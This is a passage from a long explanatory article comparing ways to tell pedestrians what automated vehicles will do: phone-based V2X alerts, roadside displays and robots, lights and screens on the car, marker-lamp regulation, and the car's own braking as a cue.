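All the messages sent directly arrived, as did 95 percent of those sent through the network. The rest reached the server, but the position data were too inaccurate for it to identify which pedestrian to warn. These results were obtained under open sky, with dedicated circuits and nobody else connected, so they would probably be worse on a city street.

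The test also covered a pedestrian hidden from the driver by a tall vehicle. The car's software worked out the hidden area and sent a query to check whether anyone was in it. The driver received the answer in an average of 79 milliseconds by direct radio and 131 milliseconds through the network.

The second test looked at how people respond. Because testing with real cars is dangerous, Honda employees wore a headset and crossed a virtual street nine times. A car came from the right on three crossings. A side task drew their attention to the left. On the first approach, nobody had told them what the phone's alert was for.

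All of them noticed the sound, wherever they kept the phone. Half missed the vibration when the phone was in a breast pocket or a bag, and only half of those holding the phone noticed the display. More than 70 percent of the people who noticed the alert understood it the first time they heard it. Excluding those who had already seen the car, 97 percent of the people who noticed the alert stopped, either immediately or after looking around. On average, they stopped 1.25 seconds after the alert.

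| Step | Direct radio | Mobile network |
|---|---|---|
| Processing in the car | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| Transmission | 25 ms | 39 ms |
| Processing on the server | none | 16 ms |
| Pedestrian notices and stops | 1,250 ms | 1,250 ms |
| Total | 1,313 ms | 1,343 ms |

The choice of radio route changes the delay by 30 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h moves about 40 centimetres. The person's reaction takes up more than nine-tenths of the total delay. In that time, someone walking at 1.2 metres a second covers up to 1.5 metres, so the alert is useful only to a person still at least that far from the car's path. Horiuchi and colleagues accept that it would come too late for someone who dashes out just ahead of a car, and want software that predicts the dash.

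These results are encouraging about sound, but limited. The participants all worked for the company, and the paper doesn't say how many there were. They crossed a virtual street, knowing that no car could hurt them. The alert warned them to take care because a car was coming. Nobody tested a message that a car was going to stop.

5GAA's members have demonstrated several other designs. In Hamburg, Deutsche Telekom and Continental used an app and a cloud service that learned how people and vehicles move through a junction, and 5GAA credits the service with fewer false warnings. LG's app in Seoul exchanged Personal Safety Messages over the mobile network. In Hildesheim, Bosch fitted an electric bicycle with direct radio to send VAMs with a predicted path. In Aldenhoven, Vodafone, Porsche and the mapping company HERE used a 5G network to share what a car's sensors had detected.

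The best-measured evidence in the same report is about drivers. University of Florida researchers had 50 people drive a circuit with or without alerts from TravelSafely, the app Bellevue is testing. Drivers with alerts were less likely to speed in school zones and more likely to see a cyclist the researchers placed on the route. The sample of valid data was small, and a driver's phone stays in one place in the car, unlike a pedestrian's phone, which moves around during a trip.

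### Position error against the width of a lane

The most serious technical objection is that a phone's position is often too imprecise to show which side of the kerb its owner is on. If the satellite error across the road follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three metres, the phone of someone in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would report the right lane only about 44 percent of the time. For someone waiting one metre back from the kerb, it would report a position in the road about 37 percent of the time, and a system that relied on it would give many false alarms. With a standard deviation of half a metre, the phone would wrongly place that person in the road only about 2 percent of the time.

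Genovese, Rapelli and colleagues (2024), in *ETSI-Compliant Protection of Connected Vulnerable Road Users*, tested a better receiver. They fitted a child's stroller with a V2X radio and a satellite receiver capable of centimetre accuracy, and pushed it round Turin. Its traces were notably more accurate than those from smartphones, but the heading wandered so much on straight stretches that the 4-degree threshold triggered 61 percent of all messages on a walk round one block. Raising the threshold to 10 degrees cut the share to 28 percent, and the remaining messages of this kind came at corners, where the stroller did turn. Between tall buildings, the recorded path bent although the stroller's route didn't.

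Supporters of the phone reply that it needn't work alone. A camera on a car or a pole can fix a person's position to well within a lane, and a receiver can use the position confidence ellipse in each VAM to discount a poor position. ETSI recommends checking a warning against other messages or sensors before acting on it, and raising an alarm only if the danger persists over several messages. This reduces false alarms, but each extra message adds delay, and the standard still leaves it to the person to recognise a false warning and avoid an accident. Relying on a camera also weakens the case for the phone, because if a camera has to confirm where the pedestrian is, the car has already detected them and the phone is needed only to deliver the alert.

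### Radio, battery and a crowded channel

According to Genovese and colleagues, no smartphone supported the frequencies for direct V2X radio in 2024, so they needed a stroller to carry the equipment. Phones can use the mobile network instead, and the Honda figures show that this adds little delay, at least on a quiet network. Horiuchi and colleagues expect delays to grow as more devices connect. Using the mobile network also requires a server with an up-to-date position for everyone nearby.

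Battery drain comes largely from checking the position ten times a second. Martín-Pérez and colleagues argue that pedestrians don't need this, and part of their reasoning is simple enough to follow by hand. If software checks ω times a second, a person walking at speed σ passes the distance threshold Δ at check number ωΔ/σ, rounded up to a whole number. The rate of messages due to movement is therefore

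ω ÷ ⌈ωΔ/σ⌉.

A phone moving at 1.34 metres a second with a threshold of 4 metres sends one message about every three seconds, whether it checks ten times a second or twice. More frequent checks help catch sudden turns and changes of speed, so the full calculation accounts for these and for colliding radio messages. It still lowers the checking rate by more than 30 percent, and in simulation the messages then arrived more reliably and at shorter intervals. How much longer a real phone's battery would last depends on what else the phone is doing.

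A crowded channel is a harder problem, particularly in the 30 megahertz that US regulators have left for V2X. The rule meant to make devices send more often near danger can also be triggered by a harmless crowd. When Genovese and colleagues simulated an avenue in Turin, pedestrians waiting at a red light came within each other's minimum distance, so their devices sent up to ten messages a second although nobody was at risk. A hundred devices sending at that rate would produce 1,000 messages a second, the same number as a hundred moving cars.

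The standard already includes remedies, and they work to a degree. In a simulation of two people walking together, the rule for skipping redundant messages cut transmissions by 78 percent. The average distance a person walked between messages rose from 0.78 to 1.42 metres, about a second's walk. Clustering could cut more transmissions, since a hundred people in five groups of 20 would need only five senders.

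But organising a cluster takes messages. Valle, Bleckert and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Negotiated Implicit ETSI VAM Clustering*, cite an earlier simulation in which requests to join a cluster caused 40 percent of messages and the loss of a cluster's leader caused another 38 percent. They propose clustering without negotiation. A device stops sending when it receives a message from a neighbour offering to cover the area around it, and starts again when it leaves that area or the neighbour's messages stop.

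In simulated streets with bicycles and cars, Valle and colleagues' clustering scheme cut the load on the channel by about 20 percent compared with ETSI's method, and a larger share of the cyclists had been heard from in the previous three seconds. For pedestrians, they compared it only with using no clusters, and found that it kept people about as visible with far fewer messages. The simulations assumed accurate positions, and the team warns that errors of less than a metre, added up between devices, could put the wrong people in a group or keep the right ones out. They say it is still an open question how any of these methods will perform at scale.

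### Privacy and attention

A pedestrian's messages leave a trail, just like a car's. ETSI acknowledges a trade-off between safety and privacy, and has designed the VAM to limit the loss of privacy. Pedestrians' devices use pseudonyms, as cars do, and change all their identifiers together so that an unchanged one can't link the old pseudonym to the new one. The VAM gives a person's size only as a coarse class, because exact measurements could single them out. Members of a cluster leave no individual trail while they are silent, and should take new identifiers when they leave the cluster. These measures don't stop someone from following a pedestrian in person, which is possible without the radio messages.

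Some privacy risks remain. A transmitter can have physical quirks that identify it regardless of what its messages contain, and a device with a small stock of certificates may reuse them. ETSI recommends a policy on certificates for pedestrians but leaves it to others to write. When messages go through the mobile network, the operator of the server receives everyone's positions. Pseudonyms protect less against a company that also runs the users' accounts than against an eavesdropper at the roadside.

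Bied and colleagues think people will easily ignore or misinterpret a phone's buzz or alarm, since phones make such noises all day and nobody associates them with traffic. In Horiuchi and colleagues' results, however, everyone noticed the sound and most people understood it without an explanation, though it had no competition from other phones and no history of false alarms. A warning on the screen also draws people's eyes down when they should be on the road, and half of the people holding a phone missed the display. This favours sound, with the screen as a supplement, as the Honda team recommends. Whether people come to rely on such warnings and stop looking is a question for later.

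### How many encounters the phone would cover

Even a perfect warning works only if both the vehicle and the pedestrian have the equipment. If 30 percent of vehicles and 30 percent of pedestrians have it, and the two are spread evenly, warnings cover 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 percent, of encounters.

One connected car can warn a pedestrian that it is coming, but an assurance that it is safe to cross needs an answer from every car that could reach the crossing. If 30 percent of pedestrians and 30 percent of cars are connected, and two cars are approaching, the pedestrian could get that assurance in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or less than 3 percent, of cases.

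| Vehicles equipped | Pedestrians equipped | One car approaching | Two cars, both must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 90% | 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 9% |

Supporters can fairly say that equipment won't be spread evenly. If half of a country's districts had 60 percent of both vehicles and pedestrians equipped and the other half had none, the averages would still be 30 percent, but 18 percent of encounters would be covered. Pedestrians may also become equipped faster than cars, because an app can spread faster than a car fleet turns over. Horiuchi and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 80 percent of the world's people had a smartphone, though far fewer would have the right app running with location switched on. Vehicle adoption is at an early stage even in China, the country with the largest reported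 numbers, where 4 percent of new cars have factory-fitted C-V2X.

The table also shows that it would help most if every pedestrian in a place could receive the message, as in the last row. A display at the kerb would make this possible.

### Displays, poles and robots at the crossing

The receiver can be installed at the crossing instead of carried by the pedestrian. A roadside unit receives messages from approaching cars, checks their signatures and works out which cars will reach the crossing and when. It then changes a signal that anyone can see, such as the crossing's lights, a lamp on a pole or a panel at the kerb. The crossing doesn't move, so its position is known exactly. Pedestrians don't need a battery or an app, and they don't give up any record of their movements.

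The sixteen researchers in the 2021 interviews expected smart infrastructure to play a large part, but worried about the cost of building and maintaining it. Most of the equipment so far serves vehicles. For instance, the roadside unit that Intel and the V2X supplier Cohda Wireless demonstrated in Arizona detected pedestrians at a junction and reported them to cars.

A kerb display that receives only awareness messages can accurately show only a caution, such as "car approaching". A display that invites people to cross also has to account for cars without a radio. Cameras or radar on the pole can detect those cars and measure their speed, but they can't detect what a car's software has planned. An ordinary traffic light avoids this problem by giving the pedestrian priority and requiring every driver, human or software, to stop.

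Bied and colleagues propose a more unusual relay, a humanoid robot that stands at the crossing and directs people as a police officer would. The main argument for it is that people already understand a raised hand. The robot could also go wherever the normal signals had failed. An earlier project, IPA2X, put a real robot with V2X beside a street, where it used simple lights and sounds to help children, older people and people with disabilities cross.

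In its demonstration, the ROBOPOL team stood a robot 165 centimetres tall on a pavement at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, with a V2X unit on its back. The approaching vehicle was an electric bicycle with the same type of unit. The software used the robot's camera to detect people within two metres and treated anyone facing the robot as wanting to cross. It then collected awareness messages from vehicles up to 400 metres away and projected each vehicle's position forward in a straight line at its current speed.

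If the bicycle was projected to reach the crossing area within five seconds, the robot held up a hand and played the word "stop". It also sent a hazard notice, which appeared on the bicycle's small screen as a warning of a pedestrian ahead. Once the bicycle had passed, the robot gestured for the person to cross and played "you can cross".

The demonstration shows that the parts work together on a quiet campus street. However, the hazard check used only V2X messages, so the robot would have missed a car without a V2X radio and could have waved a pedestrian out in front of it. In the team's full design, the robot uses its own sensors and those of connected vehicles to detect all traffic, which would include cars without radios if the sensors worked well enough.

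The method can also be too cautious when a car is about to stop. The car in the earlier example is 60 metres away and about to brake for the pedestrian, but it would arrive in 4.3 seconds at its current speed, so the robot would hold the person back. To avoid this, the robot would need the car's planned path, sent in a manoeuvre coordination message.

No one has yet measured how people cross with the robot's help. At a conference, about 20 visitors watched a 360-degree video of the scene in a virtual-reality headset. Most of their comments were favourable, but some visitors worried that a late gesture would confuse people or make them lose trust in the robot.

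Robots, poles and panels also work only where someone has put them. 5GAA lists identifying high-risk locations among the remaining tasks, and those locations would be sensible places to start. The woman who died in Tempe was crossing the road at night, away from any crosswalk, where a city would be unlikely to install a display.

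## The case for lights and displays on the vehicle

A display on a vehicle is available at every crossing the vehicle reaches, not just those with a display installed at the kerb. An external human–machine interface (eHMI) is a set of lights, a screen, a projector or a loudspeaker that an automated vehicle uses to communicate with people outside it. Pedestrians do not need a phone or an app, so everyone on foot who can see or hear the signal moves to the bottom row of the earlier table of encounters. The remaining limit is the share of vehicles that have an interface.

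Supporters of lights and displays point out that without a driver, pedestrians lose eye contact and hand signs. Brill, Payre and colleagues (2023), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, expect this loss to frustrate pedestrians and cause more standstills, in which the car and the person each wait for the other. They also cite an analysis which found that in about 53 percent of collisions with pedestrians, critical safety information either didn't reach the person or wasn't recognised. This figure is weaker support for displays than it seems, because it doesn't separate people who got no signal from people who missed one, and a new light on the car would do little for somebody who wasn't looking.

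The history of car lighting is a better argument. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) point out in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* that people once regarded turn signals and brake lights as optional additions to hand signals. Regulators gradually standardised their colour and position, and people now understand them without explanation. A light that means "yielding" might become familiar in the same way.

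### From the decision to the pedestrian's reading of it

In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 50 km/h, 60 metres from a crossing, when its software decides to stop. To signal this decision, the software needs a rule for when a plan counts as yielding, because cars also slow down for bends, red lights and parked vans. A plan might count as yielding if it ends in a stop before the crossing and the sensors have detected someone waiting there.

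After the lamps change, the pedestrian has to notice the signal, understand it and connect it with the right car, as she would with an alert on a phone. She also has to believe it and check that nothing else is coming.

Suppose the lamps change as the car begins to brake, and a pedestrian needs one second to notice and understand them. She sets off at 1 second and reaches the far side of the seven-metre road at 6.8 seconds. Without the signal, if she needed three seconds to be sure that the car was braking, she would get there at 8.8 seconds, two seconds later.

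A light could save more time by coming on before the brakes. In the earlier example, a car that decides to stop when it is still 100 metres away holds its speed for another 4.9 seconds. A light that came on at the moment of the decision would reach the pedestrian 4.9 seconds before any movement cue. But during that time she would see a car signalling that it is yielding while it approaches at 50 km/h, and to act on the light she would have to trust it over what she sees of the car's movement. If she then turns away and the car cancels its stop, someone else may already have read the light and stepped out. Designers can avoid both problems by turning the light on only when the car brakes, but they then give up most of the head start.

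Timing a signal is also difficult when it is meant for human drivers. *External HMI for Automated Vehicles* (Gao and Martens, 2022) reviews about thirty publications on how drivers deal with automated vehicles. In one study, drivers found an earlier signal more cooperative and less ambiguous because it gave them longer to plan, but it could also be misread. In another, drivers were less willing to cooperate when there was a long time before a possible collision, probably because nothing seemed urgent. Gao and Martens conclude that a signal should come early but within a limited period, and they leave its length to further research.

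### Lights, words, projections, faces and sounds

The table below gives Tran and colleagues' counts of publications on external interfaces by type of design. A publication can appear in more than one row.

| Type | Publications | Examples | What it can express | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light strips and lamps | 163 | Light band round the body, brake lights at the front | That the car's state has changed, to people on any side | The code is abstract, so people have to learn it first |
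| Screens with text or icons | 153 | Drive.ai's panels with messages in English | A specific message that needs little learning | Foreign languages, unfamiliar icons, distance |
| Eyes and faces | 47 | Jaguar's Virtual Eyes, Semcon's Smiling Car | That the car has detected someone | Detecting a person is not the same as stopping for them |
| Sounds | 44 | Kia's directed warning sounds | A warning to people who aren't looking | Street noise, and confusion if many cars make them |
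| Projections on the road | 37 | Mercedes-Benz's projected crosswalk | Where the car will go or stop | Bright daylight, bad weather, a low viewing angle |

Pedestrians can understand a word such as "stopping" without learning a code, but text is hard to read from a distance. The smallest letter that a person with normal eyesight can read covers about a twelfth of a degree of their view, or 9 centimetres at 60 metres. Comfortable reading takes letters about four times as tall, or 35 centimetres. If each letter and the gap after it take up 0.7 of the letter's height, "stopping" would be 8 × 35 × 0.7 ≈ 196 centimetres wide, which is wider than most cars.

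A panel with 15-centimetre letters would be 84 centimetres wide and fit easily, but people could read it comfortably only within about 26 metres. The braking car in the example reaches that distance three seconds after it starts to slow down, about when its slowing becomes obvious. Someone with sharp eyes could read the word sooner. No standard settles how large the letters should be. Tran and colleagues note that researchers have borrowed ISO 9241-303, a general standard for electronic displays, but that people disagree about whether it suits the longer distances of a street.

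Projections are even harder to see from a distance. A pedestrian whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground sees a symbol projected on the road in front of a car almost edge-on if its near edge is 50 metres away. If the symbol is three metres long, it looks no taller than a 9-centimetre upright strip at that distance. A projected crosswalk is useful only when the car is close, and by then the car has usually stopped or nearly stopped. In a driving-simulator study that Gao and Martens describe, a display on the front of the car made encounters at a narrow passage more efficient than a projection did, possibly because drivers could see the display better.

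A light strip is cheap and works from further away because it has no detail to make out. In an earlier catalogue of 70 concepts by Dey and others, 64 percent needed only widely available technology, such as light strips. But a pedestrian who sees a turquoise band begin to pulse for the first time can't know whether the car is about to stop, about to go, or charging its battery. Existing traffic colours don't solve this, because a green light on the front of a car could mean either that the pedestrian may go or that the car is going.

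Some displays use eyes or a face to imitate the eye contact that pedestrians lose with automated vehicles. Jaguar's concept car has large eyes that turn towards a pedestrian, and Semcon's concept car displays a smile. Eyes can show only that the car has noticed someone. A driver's glance shows no more than that, since the driver may well still drive on. Reviewers report that people often rank messages about what the car will do above messages about what it has detected, though not in every study.

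Sound is the only type of signal on the list that reaches a person looking the other way. It also reaches everybody else in the street, and a chime from one of four cars at a junction doesn't identify which car made it. Kia and Volvo have proposed sounds that a car could aim at one person.

Several of these weaknesses shrink at low speed. Brill and colleagues are mainly concerned with shared spaces, streets without kerbs or formal priority where people and vehicles negotiate as they go. Small automated shuttles, which rarely exceed 20 mph, often operate there. The person and the vehicle may be five or ten metres apart, close enough for the person to read a short text easily, and no traffic rule settles who goes first. An external interface therefore has the most to add in these spaces, but Brill and colleagues found little research on interfaces there.

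### "I am stopping" or "cross now"

An allocentric message from a vehicle's interface, such as "I am stopping", reports the vehicle's state or plan and leaves the pedestrian to draw the conclusion. An egocentric message, such as "cross now", takes the pedestrian's point of view and tells them what to do. Audi's concept for a laser headlamp that spells "Stop!" on the road is also egocentric.

Pedestrians sometimes prefer instructions such as "cross now", which leave them nothing to work out. But the reviews that Tran and colleagues compared favour allocentric messages such as "stopping", which are less open to misunderstanding. An instruction may also fit one person and not another. If a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb and a cyclist is coming up on the inside, "cross" is right only for the pedestrian, while "stopping" is true for both.

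Another reason for a display to say "I am stopping" rather than "Cross now" is that the software controls whether the car stops. "Cross now" implies that the whole road is clear, including any lane that a lorry may be hiding from the sensors. If a pedestrian obeys and a second car hits them, the advice will have come from the first car's manufacturer. Tran and colleagues observe that research has so far largely ignored liability.

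Brake lights are allocentric signals. They show the driver behind that the car ahead is braking, and that driver decides whether to slow down or change lanes. A brake light on the front of the car would give pedestrians the same information, but pedestrians can still misread a message about the car, whether it uses lights, text or colours. For example, someone who sees the word "stop" on a bonnet can take it as a description of what the car is doing or as an order.

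### A lamp for who is driving and a signal for what happens next

Much of the recent activity concerns a different kind of light, the marker lamp, which shows that the automated driving system (ADS) is in control but not what the car will do. If the two cars in the earlier braking table both had marker lamps, the one slowing for the crossing and the one driving through at 50 km/h would show the same steady turquoise light.

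A pedestrian who sees a marker lamp knows to ignore a wave from the front seat, and a police officer can tell from it whether somebody holding a phone there is breaking the law. A marker lamp could also make a yielding signal easier to read. On a street with many human-driven cars, a pedestrian can't conclude anything from the absence of a yielding signal, since most cars have no way to show one. But if a car's marker lamp is lit and its yielding signal is not, and she knows that its maker fits both, she can conclude that the car isn't planning to stop for her.

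The reasons given to regulators have less to do with crossing the road. A September 2026 proposal to the UN's lighting experts justifies the lamps by social acceptance, easier traffic management and enforcement, and the smooth passage of emergency vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS marker lamps*, 2026). Pedestrians had come up in October 2025, when the UN's working party on vehicle lighting met. Its chair and the experts from France, Japan and the parts-makers' association CLEPA wanted the lamps to be visible from all sides and to all road users, including pedestrians, not only to the police (GlobalAutoRegs, *TF AVSR*).

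### What 620 publications add up to

Tran and colleagues reviewed 620 publications, slightly fewer than the 679 that Ma and Zhang grouped by keyword in an earlier review, but they also compared the research with what companies and regulators have done. In July 2025 they searched four databases and found 2,400 records, of which 512 remained after they removed duplicates and unsuitable papers. They added 108 more from the reference lists of earlier reviews. Of the 620 publications, 563 are mainly about external interfaces. Hardly any appeared before 2017, and then the field grew to between 90 and 100 publications a year. Tran coded every paper by hand and used software only to flag possible mistakes.

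Tran and colleagues wanted to know whether the field is converging. They considered a meta-analysis, which would have pooled the measured effects into one estimate, but decided against it because studies measured different things under the same name and many did not report effect sizes. Instead, they compared 55 reviews and taxonomies and recorded where these agreed. The consensus they report is therefore among reviewers, some of whom drew on the same experiments.

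The reviewers agree that pedestrians and automated vehicles need some form of interaction, and that messages should be simple and should inform pedestrians rather than instruct them. They disagree about whether a car needs an explicit interface in addition to its movement, which the next section covers, and about almost every detail of design. Some studies found that people prefer advice to information about the vehicle, and others found no difference. Results also conflict on whether lights work better than text, and on whether the vehicle should show what it intends to do or that it has detected the pedestrian.

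The findings conflict partly because the studies use different methods. Studies in virtual reality tend to find clear benefits, while studies with physical prototypes or a hidden driver have more mixed results. The literature also focuses on pedestrians, who appear in 424 of the publications, while cyclists appear in 51. Only 10 publications deal with places where automated vehicles already operate. The review team acknowledges that it included only papers in English and covered little of the practice in China.

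Tran and colleagues don't think one design will win. They propose a small set of basic signals that every vehicle would share, with fixed colours and simple forms. Optional additions would serve places such as shared spaces or people who need more help. They compare this with turn signals, where the rules fix the colour and blinking rate but a manufacturer can choose between a bulb and a strip of LEDs.

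The team also searched for external interfaces at 47 companies. They found 29 concepts for passenger cars, many of them elaborate, and 10 deployments, most of them simple. Standards and regulations covered even less, mainly lamps, colours and a few safety indicators. Tran and colleagues call this narrowing a funnel and regard it as healthy convergence.

That reading needs some caution. The companies behind the 29 concepts and the 10 deployments overlap only partly, so the deployments can't be treated as the concepts that survived. The 10 also include Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai, Chinese services that rely mainly on how their cars move to communicate with pedestrians. A design can also be dropped because it is expensive or because lighting law forbids it, even if no one has shown that it works badly. Regulators are now closest to writing the marker lamp into law, but that lamp doesn't tell pedestrians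 what the vehicle intends to do.

### What Waymo, Zoox and Mercedes-Benz put on the road

Waymo has gone furthest of the three. In 2020 it fitted its taxis with a dome of LEDs on the roof, at first to help riders find the right car, and it has since used the dome to show messages to other people in the street. An icon of a rider getting in or out tells them why the car has stopped (Waymo, 2023). Waymo also shows cyclists a visual cue when a door may be about to open.

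TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two messages on the dome about pedestrians crossing. Shifting grey and white rectangles mean that the car is yielding to a pedestrian, and a yellow pedestrian symbol means that somebody is crossing. The yellow symbol is probably most useful to drivers behind, because the taxi may block their view of the pedestrian. Only the rectangles convey an intention to the pedestrian at the kerb, and they are abstract, like a light strip. Both messages are allocentric, as the reviews recommend.

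Waymo's sounds mostly serve other purposes. The cars can play a melody to help riders with low vision find them, and they can give emergency crews spoken or other audio alerts. Since 2025 they have also beeped when reversing, as the law requires.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses only coloured lights and ordinary turn signals, an approach Tran and colleagues class as minimal. Pedestrians already know what a turn signal means, but they still have to judge from the car's movement whether it will stop.

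Mercedes-Benz's F 015 concept car could project an illuminated crosswalk in front of a pedestrian. The company later obtained approval for something much simpler, a set of turquoise marker lamps. It tested them in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025 on cars with its Drive Pilot system, as Potter reported in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. The lamps show that Drive Pilot is driving, but not what the car will do next.

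Other companies have tried more direct messages. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) described a blinking screen above the windscreen of Ford's test cars and English text on the sides of Drive.ai's vans in Dallas. Axios found no industry standard for such signals, or agreement that cars would have to give any. Eight years later, a pedestrian who has learnt what Waymo's rectangles mean still can't apply that knowledge to a Zoox.

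### The rules that shape the designs

Few rules deal with automated vehicles' signals directly. Older lighting rules, written for cars with drivers, limit designers more.

| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3134 | Voluntary recommended practice, 2019 | Marker lamps for automated driving |
| ISO/PAS 23735:2025 | Voluntary guidance from the standards body ISO, first edition | Ergonomics of visual signals from automated vehicles to people outside |
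| Singapore's rules for autonomous motor vehicles | Law, 2024 | Trial vehicles, including distinctive lighting that indicates automated mode |
| Chinese national standard | Draft, 2023 | Specifications for marker lamps |
| FMVSS 108 and its Canadian counterpart | Law | Colour, position, brightness and activation of exterior lamps |
| UN Regulation No. 149 | In force where countries apply it | Road projections, which may use only white symbols |

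UN Regulation No. 149 in principle allows a vehicle to project a crosswalk, because crosswalks are white, but not a red stop sign or a green arrow. The regulation does not specify the shapes, so two manufacturers could project different white symbols for the same intention. In the United States, the main obstacle to new kinds of light strip is FMVSS 108, the federal standard for vehicle lighting.

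NHTSA proposed to loosen that standard on 23 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps*, 2026). The proposal would let manufacturers fit four to eight cyan marker lamps, at least 15 inches (38 centimetres) above the ground. According to Potter, the lamps would switch on only when nobody is expected to watch the road. A driverless car without them would still be legal. Comments were open until 25 November (PolicyRisk, *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting*).

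The proposal would make it hard to build a yielding signal out of these lamps, because they would have to burn steadily and all go on and off together. A manufacturer couldn't add further cyan lights along the body either. Some reviewers have recommended cyan for external interfaces because it has no fixed meaning in traffic yet. If the proposal becomes law, cyan will mean that the car is driving itself, and a designer who wants to signal yielding in the United States will need another colour, or white, and a way around the standard's other restrictions.

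On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to make a documented case that their system is safe. The forum's rules on marker lamps are in a separate draft, which its lighting working party is still discussing. Japan's expert had urged the working party to finish the lamp rules by mid-2026, in time for the main regulation, but it missed that date.

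The drafts have gone back and forth on whether to require the lamps. In June 2026, the lighting industry's expert group GTB wrote technical specifications that required front and rear lamps, and side lamps depending on the vehicle's length. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the lamps must be blue-green and switch automatically, with no manual switch. In daylight a front lamp would have an intensity of 50 to 300 candela, below the 400-candela minimum for the daytime running lamps on many cars. By September, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026) covered only vehicles whose makers choose to fit the lamps, and included a tentative statement that nothing prevents the lamps from being prohibited.

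In mid-November the draft was still open, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a task-force meeting on it for 26 November. The meeting papers include a Chinese survey of 4,865 people in 26 provinces. In the survey, 83.6 percent supported marker lamps on automated vehicles, but only 26.1 percent would accept a higher price for the car. Among pedestrians, 72.3 percent said they hesitate when they see an automated vehicle. If pedestrians behave in the street as they said they do in the questionnaire, a lamp that makes automated vehicles easier to recognise could leave more people waiting at the kerb, unless something else about the car shows them that it is going to stop.

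## The case that the vehicle's movement is enough

Pedestrians already get information from an approaching car's speed, braking, distance and position, without a radio, lamp or screen. These are called movement cues, or implicit communication. Some researchers think these cues are sufficient. They argue that people have always crossed by watching cars rather than drivers, so although V2X does not tell pedestrians what a vehicle intends, good driving matters more than a new communication channel.

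Relying on movement requires no change to lighting law, and pedestrians don't have to learn one company's code. A yielding light can also come on when a car isn't going to stop, whereas slowing from 50 to 20 km/h is a real change in what the car is doing.

### Reading an approaching car

Time to collision is a vehicle's distance divided by its speed, or the time until it arrives if its speed doesn't change. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, ranks distance or time to collision as the most critical implicit information for pedestrians. A car 40 metres away at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) would arrive in about 4.8 seconds. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.9 seconds, so they could cross ahead of the car with 1.9 seconds to spare. At 50 km/h, the car would arrive in 2.9 seconds, leaving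 no margin.

Pedestrians don't do this division in their heads. One theory is that they judge the time to collision from how fast the car's image grows in the eye. A car 1.8 metres wide takes up about 2.6 degrees of the view at 40 metres, and at 30 km/h its image grows by about 0.54 degrees a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the time to collision, 4.8 seconds, without using the car's distance or speed. This ratio, known as tau, works less well when the car's speed is changing or the person has other things to think about, according to the literature review in Sripada's (2020) master's thesis, *Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent*.

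People also make systematic errors. Experiments that Sripada reviews found that pedestrians accept shorter time gaps in front of faster cars. They may be judging mainly by distance, or expecting any driver to stop once they step out. They also tend to underestimate speeds above about 40 km/h, and the error grows with the speed. Someone who has learnt that a 40-metre gap is safe on a slow street could therefore be badly wrong on a faster one.

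Braking changes a car's time to collision in a recognisable way. At constant speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second. If the car brakes steadily at a rate *a* to stop exactly at the crossing, its distance from the crossing at speed *v* is *v*² ÷ 2*a*. Dividing by *v* gives a time to collision of *v* ÷ 2*a*. Since *v* falls by *a* every second, the time to collision falls by only half a second every second. If the car brakes harder at first, the time to collision can rise.

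The table shows three cars that start 40 metres from a crossing at 30 km/h. The second brakes at a steady 0.87 metres per second squared, as in the gentle manoeuvre that Izquierdo and colleagues programmed into their test car. The third brakes at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds, then brakes less hard so that it would also stop at the crossing.

| Time | Keeps going | Brakes steadily | Brakes harder at first |
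|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 km/h, 4.8 s away | 30 km/h, 4.8 s away | 30 km/h, 4.8 s away |
| 1 s | 30 km/h, 3.8 s | 27 km/h, 4.3 s | 23 km/h, 5.2 s |
| 2 s | 30 km/h, 2.8 s | 24 km/h, 3.8 s | 16 km/h, 6.3 s |
| 3 s | 30 km/h, 1.8 s | 21 km/h, 3.3 s | 14 km/h, 5.8 s |

It is hard for a pedestrian to decide whether to cross in front of the steadily braking car, because its time to collision keeps shrinking. After nearly four seconds, it drops below the 2.9 seconds the pedestrian needs to cross the lane. From then on, the pedestrian has to trust that the car will keep braking. In front of the third car, a person who sets off after two seconds would get across even if the car stopped braking at that moment. This clarity may delay the third car's passengers, because if nobody crosses, the car takes about 14.6 seconds to stop instead of 9.6.

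People are fairly good at noticing braking. Sripada cites one study in which pedestrians correctly judged that a car was slowing to yield in 95.3 percent of trials, another in which only 4 percent of participants missed the braking, and a third in which 75 percent were correct. How early they notice matters more to someone waiting to cross. In one experiment, people detected braking fastest at low speeds, with strong braking, and when braking began only two to three seconds before the car would arrive. In another, most people could tell that a car was slowing when it was close and doing 15 km/h, but not when it was further away and doing 40 km/h.

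These results complicate the view that movement is enough. People detect late, hard braking fastest, but in studies of ordinary streets they feel comfortable crossing when a driver brakes early, slows considerably and stops well short of the crossing. Braking early and fairly firmly, as the third car did, is one way to make the braking both quick to detect and comfortable for pedestrians.

### How much people rely on the driver

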